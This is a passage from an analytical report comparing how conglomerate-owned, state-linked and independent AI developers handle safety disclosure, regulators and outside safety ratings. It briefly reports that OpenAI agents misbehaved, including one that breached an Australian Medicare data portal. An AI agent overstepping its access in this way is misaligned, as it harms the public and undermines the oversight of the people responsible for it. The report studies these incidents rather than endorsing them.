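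The British government did not publicly criticize Google. When asked about the company's compliance, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied in writing on July 7 that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Clark, 2025, *Google*). Clark announced no action and praised Google's latest work on deceptive models. On August 29, 60 members of Parliament published an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

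This restraint is weak evidence of leniency toward a large company, because the promises were voluntary and no British regulator could have fined Google for breaking them. Economic weight may have mattered earlier, when Britain was planning its AI regulation. TIME notes that Britain had reportedly delayed those plans to stay closer to the Trump administration, which opposed strict rules for American technology companies.

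Google's documentation has since improved. In November 2025 Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate assessment of severe risks. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google still did not name its outside testers. The next month Google DeepMind (2025) named three of them: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

Google gave its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). In October, it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

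The lawmakers' letter and new legal requirements may both have contributed to this improvement. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's reporting law took effect in January 2026.

Governments can limit disclosure too. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether other developers had given the AI Security Institute early access to their models, as Google had with Gemini 3. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) refused to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute tests. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how conglomerates and independent developers treat the institute.

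### Meta's refusal and its chatbot rules

In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. The European Commission warned that companies that did not sign might face closer scrutiny.

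Meta had plenty of other business at stake in Europe, and the Commission had fined it €200 million that April over its use of personal data for advertising. But the Commission could not lawfully use an advertising case to punish Meta for refusing to sign a voluntary code. A conglomerate's other businesses give a regulator more influence over it only where the law lets the regulator use them for that purpose.

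A developer's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence about its conduct. Meta refused, but its framework commits it to updating a model's safety report after a major incident, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral signed but had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

Meta's rules for its chatbots are a clearer failure of disclosure. On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed an internal document that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day. On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children from harm by chatbots. They included Meta, Alphabet and xAI, as well as the independent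 developers OpenAI and Character.AI, and there was no sign that the commission treated either group differently.

### Grok and Musk's other companies

xAI's chatbot Grok had two scandals in early 2025 that the company blamed on unauthorized changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives. In February Grok avoided sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May it made racially charged claims about South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising to keep them current, which is more than Google, Meta or OpenAI does. But the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that xAI had last updated them in December.

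A more serious failure began in late 2025, when users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure that a campaign group estimated from a sample of Grok's pictures.

| Authority | Response in 2026 | What followed |
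|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Both restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on January 12 | It was still publishing updates in October |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on January 26 | Vergnolle still called it a test of the law in December |
| European Union | Banned AI tools that undress people | The ban took effect in early December |

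X restricted the image tool in mid-January, while governments were threatening further action. The threat of losing users seems to have worked faster than the formal investigations, although bad publicity and pressure from business partners could also explain the change.

The scandal began before xAI joined SpaceX, so it is not evidence about how SpaceX manages an AI developer. The later disputes reveal more about how a conglomerate deals with regulators.

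In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, about $137 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. The fine followed a two-year investigation and was the first under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. SpaceX spent that amount on AI equipment in less than two days in early 2026. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X nevertheless asked a court to annul the fine.

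The US Justice Department supported X's challenge in September. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that this was the second time in three months that the department had intervened for one of Musk's companies. In July it had intervened in a lawsuit accusing xAI of running gas turbines at a data center without a permit. Its support for the same owner in disputes over online checkmarks and air pollution is consistent with the idea that influence in one area carries over to others. But the Trump administration generally objects to European rules for American technology companies, so it might have defended X under another owner.

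X has been more cooperative with Ofcom over illegal hate and terrorist content. It now sends the regulator quarterly reports on how it handles complaints. Regular reports let a regulator notice problems without waiting for a scandal. Ofcom (2026) discussed the first report in October. X was responding faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how it dealt with the illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

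The best example of pressure through another business predates the merger. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, to collect X's unpaid fines. The judge also blocked X for refusing to remove accounts or appoint a legal representative. Starlink first refused to block X, but complied within days. By October X had paid its fines and appointed a representative, and the judge lifted the block.

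The block itself cut X off from one of its largest markets, so X might have given in even without the threat to Starlink. The judge also had to treat two legally separate companies as one group, which many courts would not do. Now that SpaceX owns X and xAI, other governments may find it easier to justify similar pressure.

### Korean groups under the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess risks and prepare for safety incidents.

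That threshold seems to exclude the country's largest groups. LG trained its 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 model on about 14 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3% of the threshold. Naver and Samsung are not known to have trained a model above it either.

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Naver's revenue in 2024 was about 10.7 trillion won, so it takes in 30 million won about every minute and a half. As of December 2026, no fines had yet been possible, so there is no evidence yet from the Act on whether regulators treat large groups leniently.

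The science ministry, which enforces the Act, can also influence these companies through a competition it runs, which gives developers computing power to build Korean models. The government had close ties to two of the five finalists. In 2025 the president had appointed the head of LG's AI lab as science minister and a senior Naver researcher as presidential secretary for AI. In January 2026 the ministry kept LG in the competition but eliminated Naver, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver's political connections did not prevent its elimination, though the dispute was about national independence, not safety.

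A data breach at SK Telecom, a mobile operator in the SK group that also develops AI models, is further evidence that Korean regulators are not generally lenient toward conglomerates. The company discovered the breach in April 2025 and missed the 24-hour deadline for reporting it. That August the privacy regulator fined it about 134.8 billion won for leaking the data of 23 million users. The fine was a record, and almost 4,500 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. Regulators can evidently punish a large group when the law allows a serious fine and millions of citizens know about the failure.

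### OpenAI's disclosures

Late or missing disclosures by conglomerates are evidence about ownership only if they are less common among independent developers. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Neither Google nor Meta is known to have published a similar list.

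In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, who called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is hard to excuse because the government could have checked its own systems if it had known sooner.

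A list of 19 incidents does not mean that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than Google's. A developer that had 40 incidents, detected 80% of them and published 60% of those would publish about 19. One that had 100 incidents, detected 40% of them and published 5% of those would publish only two.

The safety reports of 2025 allow a fairer comparison, because outsiders could see when each model came out. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after the tool's release, the same delay as for Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 and said the model was not advanced enough to need one. xAI, which was not yet part of SpaceX, had published none for Grok 4 by late August. Meta's document on Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. Independent developers had the same kind of lapses, though neither Nolan nor TIME reported one at Anthropic.

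Promises to inform governments do not follow ownership either.

| Developer | Owner | Commitment to inform authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Aims to share information if a model poses a serious public risk that Google has not reduced |
| Meta | Division of a listed company | Will share summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | SpaceX | None found |
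| OpenAI | Independent | No written policy |
| Anthropic | Independent | Written procedures for reporting incidents |
| Mistral | Independent | None found |

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to share information with one another about threats and dangerous abilities. Their industry group said in February 2026 that they had done so, but gave no details. The same four companies have weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Two belong to large listed companies and two are independent, so competition is a more likely cause than ownership.

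### Predictions for disclosure and oversight

Compared with an independent developer with similar models, a conglomerate-owned developer will probably publish fewer accounts of failures that only its own employees could have noticed (low confidence, around 60%). The parent has other brands to protect, and Kim and Yi's results suggest that business groups use their discretion over what outsiders see. But the Korean accounting studies disagree, and the comparison between OpenAI and Google depends heavily on OpenAI's decision to publish its cases. A similar set of cases from Google or Meta would be good evidence against the prediction.

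If a law sets a deadline for safety reports and a regulator can impose a serious fine for missing it, ownership will probably make little difference to whether developers publish on time (around 75% confidence). The lapses of 2025 involved voluntary promises and occurred under both kinds of ownership. This prediction would be wrong if regulators enforced deadlines against small developers but excused large ones.

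A conglomerate will probably respond faster to a regulator that can restrict its other businesses than to one that can act only against its AI products (moderate confidence, around 70%). The Brazilian case supports this, but the court also blocked X itself. A powerful home government could weaken the effect by threatening to retaliate with trade measures. If a country restricted Starlink over Grok and SpaceX still refused to change the chatbot, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

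Korean authorities will probably treat the largest groups more leniently than smaller developers for similar violations of the AI Basic Act (low confidence, around 55%). The court studies support this prediction, but they cover crimes from two decades ago, and the SK Telecom fine is evidence against it. Because the Act's fines are so small, leniency would be more visible in which companies the ministry investigates than in how much they pay.

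## Safety ratings of AI developers compared by owner

Outside groups now rate AI developers on safety and openness, but none of the ratings below groups its results by owner. The broadest, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, covers nine developers in its Summer 2026 edition. Grouping their scores by owner gives a rough test of whether developers inside larger companies score differently from the rest.

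### How the index works

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3, 2026. Each indicator is a narrow question, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five developers also answered a survey. Seven independent experts then gave the developers letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and not every expert graded every area.

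Each grade counts as a number, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and the areas count equally:

overall score = sum of the six area scores ÷ 6

A change of one full letter in one area therefore moves the overall score by about 0.17.

| Developer | Country | Inside a larger company | Answered summer survey | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | No | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
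| OpenAI | US | No | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | Yes | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | No | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | Yes, since February 2026 | No | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | No | No | Not rated | 0.33 |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the table counts it as American because Alphabet owns it.

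### Owner and country

The average for the four developers inside larger companies is slightly lower than for the other five:

- inside a larger company: (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87 + 0.65) ÷ 4 = 1.21
- other developers: (2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.47 + 0.33) ÷ 5 = 1.32

A gap of 0.11 means very little with nine developers. Of the 126 ways to pick four of the nine, 57 give an average of 1.21 or less, so four developers picked at random would score this low 45% of the time. The two groups are also close in each of the six areas, with a largest gap of about 0.3 points, judging by the letter grades.

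The scores differ far more by country than by type of owner. The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04. Only 3 of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight developers give an average as low as 0.74.

Among the American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no parent company, average 2.47, while the three inside larger companies average 1.33. The overall comparison hides this gap because three developers outside the United States, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, lower the average for those without a parent. In China the order reverses, as Alibaba scores 0.87 while Z.ai and DeepSeek average 0.68. The American gap is large, but it compares only two companies with three, and the two highest scorers would both fall in the smaller group by chance one time in ten.

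Moving a single developer to another ownership category can reverse the overall result. xAI had belonged to SpaceX for only four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so it could reasonably count as independent. DeepSeek could count as part of a business group that includes High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund.

| Classification | Inside a larger company or group | Other developers |
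|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| xAI counts as independent | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek counts as part of a group | 1.06 | 1.54 |

Results for state-backed developers are just as unstable. Z.ai and Mistral, which had investors linked to their home governments by June, average 0.61, compared with 1.47 for the other seven developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI also count as state-backed because foreign sovereign funds have invested in them, the group's average rises to 1.54, well above that of the remaining five.

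Other divisions separate the scores even more than country does. The five developers that answered the survey hold the top five places and average 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. The institute describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as racing hardest toward the most advanced AI, and these four average 2.07, compared with 0.64 for the rest. Large gaps are easy to find after seeing the scores, so these figures do not prove that either division matters more than country. But they show that the possible causes are hard to separate. A developer with very capable models has more dangerous abilities to test for and more staff to answer questionnaires, and is also more likely to be American.

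### Changes between the two editions

Comparing the same developer's scores over time removes some of this confusion, since its country stays the same. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the winter edition up to November 8, 2025. SpaceX bought xAI the following February, and xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

DeepSeek's score fell slightly further than xAI's, from 1.02 to 0.47, without a change of owner. China's national AI fund completed its investment in DeepSeek only after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, so the stake cannot explain the fall. xAI's similar drop is therefore weak evidence that the merger lowered its score.

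A simpler explanation for much of xAI's fall, suggested by the area grades, is that the company answered the winter survey but not the summer one. Its governance grade fell from a D to an F and its information-sharing grade from a C to a D, which together account for about 0.33 of the 0.52 points it lost. Of the 35 survey questions, 16 concerned policies for employees who report problems, which belong to the governance area. Meta skipped the winter survey but answered the summer one, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 under the same owner.

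The merger may have led xAI to stay silent, because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and lawyers usually limit what a company tells outsiders at such a time. If so, the merger reduced xAI's disclosure but did not necessarily change how xAI tests its models.

The institute also changed the index between editions. It added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to the area of current harms, where xAI already had an F. The panel shrank from eight experts to seven, six of whom had served before. Small changes in score, such as Google DeepMind's fall of 0.07, may be due only to the change in graders.

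### Deference to regulators in China

The institute advises all three Chinese developers to publish a safety framework and to stop relying on regulation alone. It argues that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

This criticism is strongest where developers have no rule to follow. The institute reviewed Chinese law and found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covers the severe risks of the most advanced models, so a developer that waits for instructions would do little about those risks.

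Where rules exist, however, Chinese developers have good reason to take them more seriously than voluntary promises. Authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service or remove its app from stores. Officially voluntary technical standards are also close to compulsory, because regulators consult them when judging whether a company has obeyed the law. Readers can therefore infer less from the lack of a published promise when a developer is Chinese than when it is American. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese law for this reason, but some may still have expected Chinese developers to disclose information the way American ones do.

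"Passivity" does not fully describe Z.ai either. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight developers signed. Z.ai has also let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship, according to the winter edition.

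The shared criticism is more consistent with an effect of country than of ownership, because all three developers relied on the government to set the rules despite having different kinds of owners. Z.ai had state investors, Alibaba's AI work was a division of a listed company, and DeepSeek still belonged to its founder and affiliated parties. This reliance lowered their grades, but it could count in their favor when assessing whether they accept outside oversight, since obeying a regulator is one way to do so. If the government also owns shares in a developer, it is harder to tell whether the developer is obeying it as a regulator or as a shareholder.

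### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers disclose about their leading models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and what the developer does about misuse. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

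The scores below come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) and the news site Aigazine. xAI counts as independent here because SpaceX had not yet bought it.

| Owner | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Larger company | IBM 95, Google 41, Amazon 39, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 46 |
| Other | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Mistral 18, xAI 14, Midjourney 14 | 37 |

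Larger companies come out ahead, but only because of IBM. Without it their average falls to 34, below that of the other developers.

The type of customer explains the scores better than ownership does. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell mainly to businesses, average 68, while the other nine developers average 29. A bank can demand documents before it signs a contract to use an AI model, but someone who downloads a chatbot rarely asks for any. This fits Hart and colleagues' model, in which private owners improve what their customers will pay for.

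The selection of companies probably also raises the average score for larger companies. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, and only seven agreed to submit reports. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six others, of which only Alibaba belonged to a larger company. Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did not reply. None of these five received a score. Scoring them from public documents might have lowered the average for larger companies, since the six developers whose reports the researchers compiled average only 25.

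Transparency can also fall sharply without a change of control. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter criteria explain some of the decline, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, but IBM and Writer improved under the same criteria. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. A company's owner can set that priority.

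Most of the index has little to do with preventing disasters. A developer can earn points for reporting its water use or the languages in its training data. A few indicators cover outside testing and the reporting of security incidents, but the total score combines them with all the others.

### Promises made in Seoul

The 2024 Seoul summit commitments allow a more specific comparison because every signatory promised the same thing. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. They agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

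*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by late 2025. The table sorts all twenty companies by owner at that time.

| Owner | Published | Did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Larger company | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung |
| State, or state-linked shareholders | G42 | Mistral, TII, Z.ai |
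| Other | Anthropic, Cohere, Magic, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax |

Six of the eight larger companies and five of the eight other private developers kept the promise, but only one in four state-linked developers did.

Publication of frameworks also varied by country. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, compared with three of the six from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and none of the three from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks either, but they broke no promise because they never signed.

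Developers with similar owners can differ in the safety frameworks they publish, even within the same country. G42 and TII are both in Abu Dhabi and close to its ruling family, yet only G42 published a framework. G42's need to reassure foreign partners may explain this difference better than its legal form does, since it has Microsoft on its board and depends on American chips. In South Korea, Naver published a framework for severe risks, while Samsung published a framework that covers only AI running on its devices.

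A developer's rating depends heavily on which documents the raters give credit for. IBM has the highest transparency score on record, but it did not keep its Seoul promise because it summarized its existing practices instead of writing a framework for severe risks. xAI did keep the promise, although it tied for the lowest transparency score in 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the content of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Google DeepMind 20% and Naver 10%. G42's third place deserves some caution because the paper discloses that SaferAI, the organization behind the ratings, helped write G42's framework.

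The six frameworks from larger companies average 17%, and the five from other private developers average 20%. If a missing framework counts as zero, both groups average 13% and the state-linked group averages 6%. Again, developers with and without a parent company do not differ clearly. The state-linked average is lower, but it is based on one framework and three zeros for missing ones.

Developers can change even a detailed safety framework when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. SpaceX had not yet bought xAI, so a conglomerate parent was not the cause.

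### Data for a better test

None of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index has a majority state owner. The index leaves out TII, Humain, Sber and China Telecom, so it cannot be used to test predictions about state-owned enterprises. Adding them would help only if the experts could see more than published documents, because a developer with strong but secret precautions would get a poor score. The institute must assume that official reports are truthful, and it does not try to assess how much developers spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

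The index also partly measures ownership itself, because its governance area includes an indicator for whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic can earn credit for its trust before anyone knows whether the trust has changed a decision.

Owners and developers also choose each other, so differences in safety scores may reflect what the labs were like beforehand. Google bought a lab whose founders already worried about powerful AI, while Musk combined SpaceX with a lab that had only a few safety staff. This may explain the difference between Google DeepMind's score and xAI's. Anthropic's founders set up its trust because they already cared about safety, so its high score may owe more to them than to its independence.

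Rating more developers once would not solve these problems, and it would take a great many to detect even a large difference. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap:

developers needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The nine summer scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85. Researchers would need about 46 developers inside larger companies and 46 outside them to detect a half-point gap between the two groups' average scores, and far fewer developers than that train leading models.

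Comparing changes in ratings over time requires far fewer developers. Among the eight developers in both editions, the changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.26, so by the same rule researchers would need about five developers whose owners changed and five similar ones whose owners did not. The criteria and graders would have to stay the same throughout.

Comparing developers' safety by owner would require better measures than published promises. Auditors could confidentially record the share of staff and computing power that each developer devotes to preventing severe harm, the number of releases it delayed because of test results, and the days between discovering a serious failure and reporting it. Graders should not know whose records they are reading, though a famous model may be hard to disguise.

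Researchers still need to find ownership changes that had nothing to do with safety. Records of the developers that a state fund narrowly rejected would help, since these probably resemble the ones it chose. Sanders's bill could create a similar comparison, because it would take shares only from companies with more than $200 million in AI-related receipts. Researchers could compare developers just above that threshold with those just below it, provided that companies did not hold down their receipts to avoid giving up shares.
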